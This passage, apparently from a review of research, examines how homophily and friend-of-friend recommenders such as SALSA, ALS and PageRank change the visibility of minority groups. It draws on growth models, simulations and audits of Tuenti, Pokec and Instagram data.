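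In the growth model of Avin and colleagues, HITS provably ranks minority accounts below majority accounts with the same follower count, under an approximation based on group averages. The penalty increases with homophily. Popular accounts that share followers raise each other's scores, and in a homophilic network those accounts mostly belong to the majority. In simulated networks with a 30% minority and strong homophily (ρ = 0.1), the minority made up less than 20% of the top tenth of accounts ranked by HITS.

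PageRank largely reproduced the inequality in the number of links, though it disadvantaged the minority somewhat less at the very top of the ranking. Stoica and colleagues also modified HITS by reducing the influence of popular accounts and sometimes restarting the walk, which makes it resemble SALSA. These changes mostly removed HITS's extra penalty on the minority, and the ranking again reflected follower counts. Twitter's choice of SALSA over HITS may therefore have avoided one source of bias against minority accounts, though homophily could still bias recommendations through the choice of accounts in each user's circle of trust.

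### When a minority gains from homophily

The glass ceiling results assume that both groups prefer their own members equally. Stoica shows that with unequal homophily the exponents can appear in the opposite order. The ceiling then reverses, so that the minority has more of the highly connected accounts and the recommender increases the minority's lead. One reason Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau looked at this case is that men were the smaller group on Instagram but favoured each other more strongly than women did.

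In the model of Karimi and colleagues, if a 20% minority has a homophily of 0.9 and the majority is neutral at 0.5, the minority ends up with about 30% of all link ends. The exponent of the degree distribution is 2.5 for the minority and 3.3 for the majority, so the majority is now the group underrepresented among the most connected users.

A reversal is harder to achieve when the majority is homophilic too. If majority users are 1.5 times as likely to choose an in-group account as an equally popular out-group account (h = 0.6), the same equations imply that a 20% minority needs a ratio of 3 (h = 0.75) just to reach parity. In general, parity requires the minority's ratio to exceed 1 by (1 − s)/s times as much as the majority's does, where s is again the minority's share of users. This factor is 4 for a 20% minority and 9 for a 10% minority. At parity, equal numbers of links run in each direction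 between the groups, the same condition as in the two-group calculation.

In these equations, a minority never loses links by becoming more homophilic while the majority stays the same, because its members make a fixed number of links and homophily directs more of them to their own group. When both groups become more homophilic together, the harm to the minority comes from the majority's homophily. *Stronger together?* (2024) uses a different analysis and reaches a less favourable conclusion. It identifies a "homophily trap", in which more contact within the minority reduces the group's opportunities in the network, and derives a threshold between harm and benefit that does not depend on the majority's homophily. At a social gathering, for instance, members of a small group who mostly talk to each other have fewer people to meet and may end up with fewer connections on average. Whether homophily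 helps a minority therefore depends partly on whether its members replace the outside contacts they give up.

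## What simulations on artificial networks found

Researchers can use growth models to prove the direction of an effect, but only for a simple recommender and a network that grows without limit. Simulations are more flexible, though their results are less general. Researchers generate a network with a known mix of groups, run a working recommendation algorithm on it and measure each group's visibility. They can then change one setting, such as how strongly majority users prefer each other, and repeat the simulation.

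Most of this evidence comes from three studies whose conclusions seem to conflict. In one, a minority loses visibility when the majority is homophilic; in another, a minority gains visibility from its own homophily; in the third, a minority loses the most visibility when both groups are heterophilic.

### Majority homophily and the top ranks

In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021), Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues generated follow graphs of 2,000 accounts with about 6,000 follows. They used the one-way growth rule that Ferrara and colleagues later adopted, in which an account's chance of being followed depends on the homophily weight multiplied by its follower count. Some accounts are much more active than others and make a large share of the follows. The researchers set each group's homophily separately, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and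 varied the minority's size from 10% to 50%. They ran every combination ten times, producing 6,050 networks.

The researchers ranked the accounts in each network once by general PageRank and once by how many users' lists they appeared on when every user received ten Who to Follow suggestions. For each ranking, they compared the minority's share of the top ranks with its share of the network at a series of cut-offs and averaged the differences. They counted the ranking as fair if the average was within five percentage points of zero. This margin is lenient when the minority is small, so a 10% minority that averaged only 5% of the top ranks would still pass. The simulated users never act on the suggestions, so the results describe a single round of recommendations.

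Minorities were mostly underrepresented in the top ranks when the majority was homophilic and overrepresented when it was heterophilic. With a 10% minority, PageRank underrepresented the minority on average whenever the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and no lower than the minority's. When neither group was homophilic or heterophilic, the minority's size made no difference.

To see which setting mattered most, Espín-Noboa and colleagues trained a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, to predict the average gap from the network's settings. The importances of all the settings add up to 1. The majority's homophily had an importance of 0.61 for PageRank and 0.51 for Who to Follow, the minority's homophily had 0.31 and 0.37, and the minority's size had less than 0.1 for both. These figures partly reflect the range of homophily tested, which ran from total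 avoidance of one's own group to total segregation. With a narrower, more realistic range, group size would probably have explained more of the variation.

Lengthening the list rarely helped, as a minority that was underrepresented in the top 5% of ranks was usually still underrepresented in the top 80%. A longer list does include more minority accounts, even if their share stays the same. If a minority holds 4% of the ranks at every cut-off, an employer who looks at the top 400 accounts instead of the top 100 will find 16 minority candidates instead of four, but they will still make up only 4% of the list.

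The researchers also switched preferential attachment and homophily on and off to see how each affects inequality between individuals. The Gini coefficients below are for PageRank scores, not follower counts.

| How accounts choose whom to follow | Gini coefficient | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment only | About 0.5 | Within the fair range |
| Homophily only | 0.3 to 0.8 | Often large |
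| Both | 0.7 to 0.9 | Often large |

Espín-Noboa and colleagues conclude that preferential attachment is the main source of inequality between individuals. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, since homophily alone produced inequality coefficients of up to 0.8 in some networks. The evidence about inequality between groups is clearer. The two groups were about level when users chose connections by popularity alone, and gaps appeared only when users also chose by group.

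Who to Follow concentrated visibility more than PageRank did in all these types of network. Its score counts appearances in lists of ten, so an account that ranked eleventh for every user would score zero. The random forest predicted little of the variation in this concentration, and a column of random numbers predicted it better than any of the network's properties did.

### Twenty rounds of suggestions on a rewired social network

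To study long-term effects, which a single round cannot show, Fabbri and colleagues simulated users repeatedly accepting suggestions and the algorithm then working from the changed network. They used data from the Spanish social network Tuenti, with 500,000 users and 2.8 million links. Each link means that one user posted on another's wall. They split users into two groups at age 16, with the smaller group making up 30% of the sample.

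The researchers then made four altered versions, G1 to G4. They relabelled randomly chosen users to change the minority's size and redirected links until homophily reached the intended level. This method keeps much of a real network's structure but makes the groups partly artificial. In the version with a 45% minority, a third of the minority are relabelled members of the majority. In G1, G2 and G3, the majority is neutral. The minority is homophilic in G1 (10% of users) and G2 (45%), and heterophilic in G3 (30%). In G4, both groups are homophilic, the minority more strongly.

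In each round, a random 20% of users each receive three suggestions, all accounts two steps away that the system has not suggested to them before. Each user accepts one of the three on average. Over 20 rounds, this adds about two million links, an increase of roughly 70%. Users never drop a link or follow anyone without a suggestion, and no new users join. The recommenders are Adamic–Adar, SALSA, the collaborative filtering method ALS, and a random choice from the same candidates.

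All four recommenders gave homophilic minorities more than their population share of recommendations, and the minorities' share of recommendations grew over time. This also happened in G4, where the majority was homophilic too. The heterophilic minority in G3 received less than its population share, and its share of recommendations fell slightly over time. Under ALS, the homophilic minorities' share rose quickly in the first rounds and then levelled off, while under SALSA it was still rising after 20 rounds. Adamic–Adar and random choice had much weaker effects.

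Fabbri and colleagues found that how users chose from the list made little difference. They tried users who always accept the top suggestion, users who choose at random, users who favour higher positions, and a mixture of the three. Lengthening the list beyond three suggestions also changed little, and sampling fewer users per round mainly slowed the process down. They conclude that the minority's homophily determines how fast its share grows, and its size determines how much. However, they describe the underlying heat maps as showing the reverse, so this conclusion is unreliable.

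The group's gain went to very few of its members. In G1, after only five rounds, the 1% of minority accounts with the most followers (about 500 of 50,000) received more than 75% of the minority's recommendations. In G3, only the top 3% of majority accounts were still being suggested after 15 rounds. SALSA and ALS both concentrated recommendations this way. Adamic–Adar concentrated them less, with about 20% of accounts in each group receiving 75% of that group's recommendations.

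If the minority in G1 received 20% of all recommendations, twice its population share, and the top 1% of its members received three quarters of those, the other 99%, who make up 9.9% of all users, would share 5% of all recommendations. An ordinary minority user would then be recommended about half as often as under equal treatment, even though the group as a whole would count as heavily over-recommended.

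### Thirty steps with a fixed number of follows

Ferrara and colleagues combined the two designs by varying the homophily of both groups over the full range, as in the single-round study, and letting users act on the suggestions. Their networks have 1,000 accounts, 30% of them in the minority, and about 30,000 follows. At each of 30 steps, every user follows the algorithm's top suggestion, and the simulation deletes one follow at random for each one added. The deletions keep the number of follows constant and reflect the idea that people can maintain a limited number of ties. A user who starts with 30 follows still has about 11 of them at the end.

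The simulations measured how each recommender changed the minority's share of the 10% of accounts with the highest PageRank. Personalised PageRank, the Twitter method and two-step paths left this share unchanged in most networks. Where it did change, it fell more often than it rose, especially when both groups were heterophilic. Common-followed, which suggests accounts with similar follow lists, often raised or lowered the share drastically, and tended to lower it when the minority was more homophilic than the majority. Node2vec had smaller and more balanced effects.

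The paper concludes that four of the five algorithms reduced the minority's visibility more often than they increased it, counting every combination of homophily settings equally. A network in which nobody ever follows their own group therefore counts as much as one that resembles an ordinary friendship network, so the result does not mean that four in five recommenders would harm a minority on a typical platform.

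Node2vec was also the only algorithm that reduced the Gini coefficient of follower counts, so Ferrara and colleagues consider it a promising alternative. But when both groups were already homophilic, node2vec and common-followed kept increasing the proportion of follows inside each group. Node2vec may therefore spread attention more evenly among individuals while separating the groups further. Ferrara and colleagues also assume that users find every algorithm's suggestions equally relevant. If people accepted fewer of node2vec's suggestions in practice, it would reduce concentration less.

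When the majority was heterophilic, small minorities generally lost more visibility than large ones. When both groups were homophilic, the Twitter method and the two other path-based algorithms reduced the visibility of large minorities more, probably because a small minority in such a network has few top ranks to lose. Antonio Ferrara's 2026 dissertation, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, treats these effects as an example of inequality produced by network structure and optimisation together, beyond any caused by biased data or prediction errors.

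### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the conflict between the studies comes from which group's homophily they varied. Three of the four altered Tuenti networks have a neutral majority, so they mainly show what happens when the minority's preferences vary. The other two studies vary the majority's preferences as widely as the minority's. In all three studies, a homophilic minority does well when the majority is neutral.

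The remaining cases, where both groups have a preference, become easier to compare on the subtraction scale (in-group share of follows minus the share expected by chance). Let H be the minority's value on this scale and K the majority's, and let s again be the minority's share of users. The minority sends a fraction 1 − s − H of its follows to the majority, and the majority sends s − K to the minority. Under the two-group calculation, a minority is over-recommended when more follows reach it from the majority than it sends back, which is when

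(1 − s)(s − K) > s(1 − s − H), or more simply sH > (1 − s)K.

When the majority is homophilic, a 30% minority must be more than 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as homophilic as the majority to gain. In G4, the minority's homophily is 0.6 and the majority's is 0.2, a ratio of 3, so the minority gained. A majority value above 0.26 would have reversed the prediction.

The table applies the calculation to the main cases. For the networks of Ferrara and colleagues, the follow shares come from solving the averaged growth equations at the stated settings. The percentages are calculated, and simulation results appear only in the last column.

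| Network | Minority's size | Homophily, minority / majority (subtraction scale) | Minority's share of follows | Its share of two-step suggestions | Simulated outcome for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuenti G1 | 10% | +0.40 / 0 | 14% | 16% | Over-recommended, rising |
| Tuenti G2 | 45% | +0.50 / 0 | 68% | 79% | Over-recommended, rising |
| Tuenti G3 | 30% | −0.25 / 0 | 23% | 24% | Under-recommended, falling slightly |
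| Tuenti G4 | 30% | +0.60 / +0.20 | 34% | 37% | Over-recommended, rising |
| Ferrara, both groups at 0.8 | 30% | +0.14 / +0.25 | 17% | 11% | Loses top ranks |
| Ferrara, minority 0.9, majority 0.7 | 30% | +0.58 / +0.05 | 44% | 52% | Gains top ranks |
| Ferrara, both groups at 0.2 | 30% | +0.26 / −0.65 | 83% | 62% | Loses top ranks |

The simulated outcomes in the Ferrara rows are for personalised PageRank, the Twitter method and two-step paths. Both groups are homophilic in the 0.8/0.8 network and in the one with 0.9 and 0.7, but the three algorithms strengthen the majority in the first and the minority in the second. Ferrara and colleagues call this contrast a tipping point. Despite the equal settings in the 0.8/0.8 network, the minority sends 56% of its follows out of the group and the majority only 5%, because popular accounts mostly belong to the majority. At 0.9 and 0.7 the imbalance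 reverses, with 12.5% of follows leaving the minority and 25% leaving the majority.

The table also shows that the label "heterophilic" can mislead. In the last network, both groups give their own members a weight of only 0.2. Yet minority accounts become so popular that even minority users direct 56% of their follows to minority accounts, and the minority counts as homophilic on the subtraction scale. The minority in G3 keeps just 5% of its follows inside the group. A statement that heterophilic minorities lose visibility would cover both networks, although the losses have little in common.

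The two minorities also lose visibility relative to different baselines. The minority in G3 is recommended less than its share of the population would warrant. In the last Ferrara network, two-step suggestions would give the minority about twice its population share, but its starting share was much higher, so the recommender reduces an existing over-representation.

This network also explains why, to the surprise of Ferrara and colleagues, the minority's in-group follows increased while its visibility fell. In the two-group calculation, minority accounts make up 56% of minority users' existing follows and 73% of the suggestions those users see. For majority users, minority accounts make up 95% of existing follows but 57% of suggestions. Because the majority is larger, its shift away from minority accounts outweighs the minority's shift towards them.

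The studies also seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Fabbri and colleagues measure recommendation share, which responds to every suggestion. Top-rank share in a network of 1,000 covers only 100 accounts, and it cannot fall further once none of them belongs to the minority. In some homophily settings, the top ranks had no minority accounts even before the recommendations began. An unchanged share can therefore mean either that the recommender was harmless or that the minority was already absent from the top ranks. The single-round study's Who-to-Follow rankings, which are based on how many lists an account appears on, fall somewhere between these two measures.

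Another choice of measure can make separation look like a visibility gap. In *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time*, Cao, Helic and colleagues (2024) altered the homophily and group sizes of three real networks and found that extreme homophily could make recommendations less fair even when the groups were equal in size. Their main measure takes the absolute difference between the groups within each user's list and averages it over users. In a fully segregated network with two equal groups, every list contains only one group, so the measure reaches its maximum even though each group gets half of all recommendations. The result is good evidence about how mixed users' lists are, but it doesn't necessarily mean that either group is less visible overall.

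The results also depend on whether a simulation keeps old follows. In the Tuenti simulations every original link survives, so about 58% of the final network dates from before the first suggestion. The recommender has much more influence over the final structure when each new follow replaces an old one. The Tuenti design may therefore understate how far a recommender could change a network in the long run. The replacement design probably overstates it, because every new follow comes from the recommender.

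The calculation does not predict the slight decline in G3, and it cannot explain why SALSA's effect kept growing while that of ALS levelled off. It applies best to methods based on paths and random walks. Common-followed and node2vec work differently and show no tipping point between the two homophilic networks.

### The advice to "connect strategically"

Espín-Noboa and colleagues conclude from their results that a minority that ranks too low can improve its position by connecting strategically. If the majority is homophilic, minority users should become even more so. If the majority is roughly neutral, they can connect with anyone as long as they are not too homophilic. They can also become more active and follow more accounts, which raised their group's share of the top ranks in most of the simulated networks.

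The first piece of advice can be very hard for a small group to follow. Suppose majority users have a homophily of 0.8, meaning they are four times as likely to choose an in-group account as an equally popular out-group account. Under the parity condition from the growth models, a 30% minority would then need a ratio of 8, or a homophily of 0.89, so being only slightly more homophilic than the majority would not be enough. A 10% minority would need a ratio of 28. If the majority instead reduced its homophily to 0.6, the required ratios would fall to about 2.2 for the 30% minority and 5.5 for the 10% minority.

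One objection to this advice is that it makes the disadvantaged group responsible for a gap that the majority's choices largely created. According to the study's own analysis, the majority's homophily is the most important factor. A majority user would lose very little by following more minority accounts, but a minority user who follows more of their own group may lose contacts, information and professional opportunities outside it.

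Minority users also have little individual incentive to redirect their follows towards other minority accounts. Doing so raises the visibility of those accounts, but the user gains little unless they follow her back. The strategy works only if many people adopt it together. Someone who just wanted more followers might do better by appealing to the majority.

*Authenticity and exclusion* (Akpinar and Fazelpour, 2024) points to a similar conflict in content feeds. It simulated academics posting on a platform whose algorithm was based on parts of Twitter's. The follow graph was fixed, so the study does not bear directly on account suggestions. Minority researchers whose interests resembled the majority's reached more majority users with their professional posts, even though the two groups were equally interested in professional topics. In that feed, a minority user would gain reach by assimilating,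 which is the opposite of the network advice.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies may work in citation or collaboration networks but fail elsewhere. Where the strategies fail, they write, recommender systems should help under-represented groups find useful connections. That would shift part of the burden from users to the platform, which can also change what it suggests to the majority.

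### When users care about group membership

The Tuenti study and the study with replaced follows both assume that people accept suggestions without regard to group. This assumption fits oddly with homophily, since users who supposedly preferred their own group when they built the network no longer do so when a recommender suggests whom to follow. Fabbri and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations.

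Users' preference for their own group could undo the minority's gain in G4. According to the two-group calculation, 37% of the suggestions in G4 name minority accounts. If users accept every suggestion from their own group but only a quarter of those from the other, the minority gets 32% of the new follows. That is less than the 34% it had before the recommendations, so its share of follows would start to fall even though an audit of the suggestions would find a clear advantage for the minority.

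A growth model in *Network Inequality through Preferential Attachment, Triadic Closure, and Homophily* (Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that this assumption is important. The simulated networks had 5,000 accounts with a 20% minority, and newcomers made some of their links to friends of friends. The model has no recommender, but this process resembles accepting friend-of-friend suggestions. When newcomers chose evenly among friends of friends, the groups mixed more and the gap between them narrowed. The benefit mostly disappeared when newcomers applied the same homophily and preference for popular accounts as in their other choices.

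A real friend-of-friend recommender would favour popular accounts instead of choosing evenly, so the model does not contradict the proofs that such a recommender can widen the gap. Bachmann and colleagues also fitted their model to scientific collaboration and citation networks, where the version that best explained the gender gaps had bias in both kinds of link. If this also holds for social platforms, simulations with indifferent users will tend to be too optimistic about homophilic networks.

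None of the three main studies varies homophily within a group, so they cannot show what happens when a minority's most popular members have different preferences from the rest.

### People who belong to two minorities

To model more than two groups, Martin-Gutierrez, Cartier van Dissel and Karimi (2024), in *Intersectional inequalities in social networks*, built a follow network in which each account has several attributes. When one account considers following another, the model runs a separate random test for each attribute, and the account follows only if every test succeeds. If the chance of success is 0.85 for an attribute the accounts share and 0.15 for one that differs, then with two attributes the probability of a follow is 0.72 if both match, 0.13 if only one does and 0.02 if neither does.

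In one example, Black people and women are the minorities. Women as a whole have slightly more followers than men, but Black women have about half as many as Black men and about a third as many as white people. An audit by sex alone would show no disadvantage for women, and an audit by race alone would understate the disadvantage of Black women.

A minority's visibility depends on which attributes people care about and how strongly those attributes are correlated. For some combinations, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues found that some minorities had an advantage under both homophily and heterophily, which did not happen in simple two-group networks. They measured follower counts without simulating a recommender, but a system that recommends accounts in proportion to their followers would reproduce these differences, and further homophily among followers could widen them.

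### Simulated users based on language models

A newer approach simulates user behaviour with language models instead of fixed formulas. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) used four models, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, to grow networks of 1,500 accounts. For each newcomer, the program gives the model one of the newcomer's attributes, such as gender or political orientation, and a list of 10 or 50 randomly chosen members with their attributes and numbers of connections. The model then selects two, three or five of these members for the newcomer to connect to.

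Over more than a million decisions, the models favoured well-connected accounts and accounts that shared their attribute. Politics and religion divided the networks most, while age and gender had milder effects. One group also chose the other more readily than it was chosen in return. This kind of imbalance can bias a recommender towards one group.

The model's choices are weak evidence of how people choose, because the instructions give it almost nothing to base a decision on except popularity and one social attribute. The networks also start with groups of equal size, and the study does not measure minority visibility. However, its design could easily be adapted by replacing the random list of members, which already works like a crude recommender, with the output of SALSA or ALS. Acceptance in that test would depend on both popularity and group.

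Simulated platforms allow larger experiments. *Y Social* (2024) describes one whose language-model users can follow each other and receive account suggestions based on shared contacts. Researchers can give different users different recommenders, as in a live experiment. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists several other simulators in which connections change over time. The studies it reviews deal mostly with polarisation, the spread of opinions and the selection of content, so these tools have been little used to study which groups gain followers.

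## Recommenders run on data from real social networks

An artificial network contains only the patterns that a researcher builds into it, so researchers also run the same recommenders on data from real platforms, which have unplanned features such as a handful of very popular teenagers or a close circle of friends from one school. They take a snapshot of who links to whom, label each account by gender or age, compute suggestions for every user, and count how many suggestions name members of each group.

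The researchers need just the network data and a published algorithm such as SALSA. They don't use the platform's own system, and no user sees the suggestions, so the results show only whom that algorithm would suggest on that network in a single round.

### Tuenti and Pokec, split by gender and age

Fabbri and colleagues (2020) used samples of 500,000 accounts from two social networks, Tuenti in Spain and Pokec in Slovakia. They divided the Tuenti users in three ways (by gender, at age 16 and at age 30) and the Pokec users at age 21. Users under 21 were a minority of 46% in the Pokec sample, while users over 30 were a minority of only 4% in the Tuenti sample.

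Four recommenders each gave every user five suggestions, or 2.5 million per network. Three were Adamic–Adar, SALSA and the collaborative filtering method ALS. The fourth picked at random among friends of friends. It is a useful comparison because, like many real systems, it suggests only accounts two steps away, but it does not rank them.

The paper reports disparate visibility scores, which are converted to recommendation shares in the table. The last column shows the results of the two-group calculation from the mathematical models, using each network's group sizes and homophily. Both the shares and the last column were calculated from the paper's tables and are not published results.

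| Minority | Share of users | Random friend of friend | Adamic–Adar | SALSA | ALS | Two-group calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuenti, under 16 | 30% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 35.5% | 40.9% | 34.4% |
| Pokec, under 21 | 46% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 60.2% | 68.4% | 54.2% |
| Tuenti, over 30 | 4% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Tuenti, women | 39% | 35.5% | 34.0% | 32.1% | 32.7% | 35.2% |

All four recommenders gave the two younger groups more than their population share of recommendations and gave women and the over-30s less. Under SALSA, the average woman on Tuenti appeared in 4.1 recommendation lists, compared with 5.6 for the average man. The widest gap in percentage points came from ALS on Pokec, where users under 21 appeared in 7.4 lists on average and older users in 2.9. Under SALSA, the over-30s appeared in about 3.4 lists each, compared with 5.1 for younger users, but this estimate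 is rough because rounding has a large effect on a population share of only 4%.

No recommender comes closest to parity in every row. Adamic–Adar comes closest for the under-16s, random choice for women and for the under-21s on Pokec, and ALS for the over-30s. A platform that picks the algorithm with the smallest gap for one group could therefore end up with a larger gap for another.

### How much of the gap comes from the network

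The random recommender ignores popularity and the number of shared contacts, yet it produces a gap in every row. Women make up 39% of the Tuenti sample but receive 35.5% of the random suggestions. SALSA lowers their share to 32.1%. Limiting suggestions to friends of friends accounts for 3.5 percentage points of the total 6.9-point shortfall, and SALSA's ranking adds the other 3.4.

The relative contributions of the candidate pool and the algorithm vary from case to case. Under-16s gain 3.1 points from the random choice, and ALS adds another 7.8. On Pokec, under-21s gain 7.7 points from the random choice and another 14.7 from ALS, so the algorithm contributes nearly twice as much as the candidate pool. Users over 30 lose a third of their population share under the random choice, and the other three recommenders hardly change the result. Adamic–Adar stays within 1.5 points of the random figure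 in every row.

The two-group calculation, which uses only the size of each group and how often each group links to the other, comes close to the values in the random column. It is off by 1.3 points for the under-16s and by half a point or less in the other rows, while the gaps themselves range from 1.3 to 7.7 points. This suggests that the mixing between the groups explains most of the gap under a random choice, and that finer details of who knows whom matter less.

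The calculation's condition for under-recommendation implies that links from women to men outnumbered links from men to women on Tuenti, and that over-30s linked to younger users more than younger users linked to them. It also implies that under-16s linked to older users less than older users linked to them. These inferences assume that members of both groups in each comparison make equally many links, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

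The match is weaker evidence than it may look, because three of the four rows come from the same platform. The calculation and the random recommender also both move from a user to a friend of a friend, so some agreement was to be expected.

The gap under random choice is also slightly larger than the gap in the existing links, because a second step through a homophilic network widens it. A system that drew suggestions evenly from the whole network would suggest each group in proportion to its size, but most users would have no reason to follow the strangers it suggested.

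Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the direction and extent of the visibility gap may depend largely on each group's homophily. The comparison supports this for direction in all four cases, but less well for extent, since ALS gave the under-21s on Pokec 14 points more than their homophily alone would predict. ALS summarises the whole network in short lists of numbers, which may reproduce large, dense clusters of users better than the rest of the network. If so, its effect on a group depends on how tightly the group's members link to one another as well as how often they link outside it.

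### Equally popular accounts, unequal recommendations

In the same paper, however, Fabbri and colleagues found that minority accounts received fewer recommendations than majority accounts with similar follower counts, even where the minority as a whole received more than its population share. A teenager could belong to an over-recommended group and still appear in fewer recommendation lists than an equally popular adult.

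Both findings can be true if the minority has disproportionately many hubs (accounts with very many followers). In an invented example, a network has 1,000 users, 300 of whom belong to the minority.

| Type of account | Minority accounts | Majority accounts | Recommendations per minority account | Recommendations per majority account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 20 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All others | 280 | 690 | 1 | 2 |

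Minority accounts do worse in both rows. But the minority as a whole receives 2,080 recommendations and the majority 2,380, so 30% of the users get 47% of the recommendations. The 20 minority hubs receive 87% of their group's total. The other 280 minority accounts, 28% of all users, together receive about 6% of all recommendations.

The two-group calculation cannot produce this pattern because it treats all members of a group alike. In a network where the minority gains and both groups prefer their own members, it would predict more recommendations per follower for minority accounts, not fewer.

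A likely reason for the difference is that each user's list has only five places. If most minority users are two steps away from the same few minority hubs, those hubs fill the lists and leave no room for ordinary minority accounts. The hubs may also run out of people to reach. A recommender does not suggest an account to someone who already follows it, so a hub that most of the minority already follows can appear in few further minority lists. A majority hub with as many followers has a much larger group left to reach.

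Group totals can hide this concentration, as in the repeated-round simulations on altered Tuenti networks. A platform could accurately report that teenagers are only 30% of its users but receive 41% of its suggestions, yet those figures would reflect the experience of very few teenagers.

Comparing accounts with equal follower counts cannot replace comparing group totals, because it does not account for any past disadvantage in gaining followers. An audit needs both comparisons, and preferably also the share of recommendations that goes to the median member of each group.

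### Instagram, where women outnumbered men

Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau ran their two-step walk and Adamic–Adar on data from Instagram. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021), who reused the data in *Chasm in Hegemony*, report that it covers 553,628 users from 2014 and 2015. The researchers inferred each user's gender from their name. Women made up 54.4% of the sample, but Zhang and colleagues still treat them as the disadvantaged group, partly because men did better in the distribution of links.

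A link in this network is a like or a comment, not a follow. According to *How algorithms pick winners and losers* (Mock, 2018), the team chose likes and comments because they show more active engagement than following does. The data predate Instagram's "Suggested Accounts" feature, so the network reflects how people behaved without such suggestions. The test then adds a recommender to it.

The main figures come from *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018), Columbia University's own report on the research. Martineau words some of them as rates within each gender, such as 52% of men and 48% of women receiving at least 10 likes or comments. Because each pair adds up to 100%, the figures are more likely the gender split among all accounts above the threshold, and the table treats them that way. The last column is calculated from those shares and women's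 54.4% share of the sample.

| Accounts counted | Women's share | A woman's chance of being in this set, relative to a man's |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 connections | 48% | 0.77 |
| At least 10 recommendations, Adamic–Adar | 36% | 0.47 |
| At least 10 recommendations, two-step walk | 30% | 0.36 |
| Top 0.1% by connections | 54% | 0.98 |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, Adamic–Adar | 26% | 0.29 |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, two-step walk | 28% | 0.33 |

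The rows with a threshold of 10 are hard to compare because ten recommendations may be rarer than ten connections. If women were already scarcer among more popular accounts, a stricter threshold would lower their share even if the recommender changed nothing. The top 0.1% gives a cleaner comparison because it contains about 550 accounts in each case. Entering it took at least 320 connections, but only 23 recommendations under Adamic–Adar or 12 under the two-step walk. Men's share was 46% by connections and 72% to 74% by recommendations, a difference too large for chance alone to plausibly explain in groups this size.

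Men's share of the most-engaged accounts before any recommendations is less certain. Mock puts it at 48% and Martineau at 46%, a minor difference, but Stoica states in her 2020 slides that men had most of the high connection counts despite being the minority, and The Morning Paper also describes women as under-represented at the top. The recommenders therefore either widened a lead men already had or, if the 46% figure is right, created one at the very top. In every description, men's share was much larger after the recommendations than before.

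The researchers identify unequal homophily as the cause. Martineau reports that men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on a man's photo as on a woman's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to choose a woman's. These preferences seem too weak to push women down to 26% of the top accounts, and they do have little effect on the average account. The two-group calculation with these ratios gives women between 49% and 54% of two-step recommendations, depending on whether the ratios already allow for the larger number of women. Mock likewise reports that the algorithms recommended men only "slightly more often" overall.

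Women therefore lost visibility mainly in the top ranks. The gap in recommendation share on this network was at most a few points, but women were almost absent from the top ranks relative to their numbers. Preferential attachment may explain this, since it compounds small differences among the most popular accounts, which a random walk visits repeatedly.

A reader of The Morning Paper objected that people follow accounts because they like the pictures, so men's photos may have been more popular and the recommendations may have been fair. The blog notes that the difference in homophily remained after the researchers controlled for how much content people produced, but this does not control for quality. A mathematical argument partly addresses this objection. If everyone had the same taste for men's photos, a two-step walk would on average recommend men in proportion to the likes they already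 had. An extra shift towards men requires men and women to choose differently. Quality could still partly explain men's initial lead, and the argument is more secure for group averages than for the top 0.1%.

In the same data, Zhang and colleagues found that women's share first rose and then fell as the number of connections increased. They named this pattern the "chasm effect" and also found it in group memberships on the Chinese messaging service QQ. Women were 42.5% of QQ's roughly 273 million users, and the proportion of groups with more than that share of women rose with group size up to 55 members, then fell. A researcher who looked only at the lower part of such a distribution could conclude that the network favours women, and one who looked only at the top could conclude that it favours men.

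Women's basic visibility looks better in another Instagram sample. *A Unified Seeding Framework* (2020) reports that women were 54% of the people giving likes and 59% of those receiving them, with almost the same figures for comments. These percentages count people, not the number of likes each one received, so men could still have an advantage among the most popular accounts.

Women lost visibility on both Tuenti, where they were the minority, and Instagram, where they were the majority, so group size alone cannot explain the result.

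### Citations, retweets, blogs and politicians

Espín-Noboa and colleagues added four real-world networks to their simulations. Only one came from a social platform. It consisted of retweets among 4,971 Twitter users whom earlier researchers had labelled hateful or normal. The other three consisted of citations among 1,853 physics articles, links among 1,224 American political blogs from the 2004 election, and links among the Wikipedia pages of 3,159 American politicians.

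The study lists the fraction of links within and between the groups. The last two columns of the table are not results from the paper but are calculated from these fractions. They show how many links each minority receives and how often a two-step walk from a random member would end at a member of that minority. The first two rows show how differently two minorities can fare.

| Minority | Share of members | Share of links received | Share of two-step suggestions |
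|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful users in the retweet network | 10.9% | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Women among politicians on Wikipedia | 15.2% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Left-leaning blogs | 48.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Articles in the smaller physics subfield | 37.6% | 32.3% | 36.5% |

A group's share of suggestions can differ from its share of links because the walk starts from every member equally often, while some members make many more links than others. Hateful users retweeted heavily and mostly retweeted each other. A friend-of-friend recommender on that network would give them a share of suggestions more than two and a half times their share of the population. They are a numerical minority, but few people would call their extra visibility a success for fairness.

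Espín-Noboa and colleagues ranked the members of each network by PageRank and by the Who to Follow method, then checked which growth rule best reproduced the resulting inequality. For PageRank, preferential attachment alone best reproduced the inequality in the citation and retweet networks, but the two networks of web links also required homophily. The researchers attribute this difference to the kind of network, since people who add links to a web page tend to choose popular sources on the same topic.

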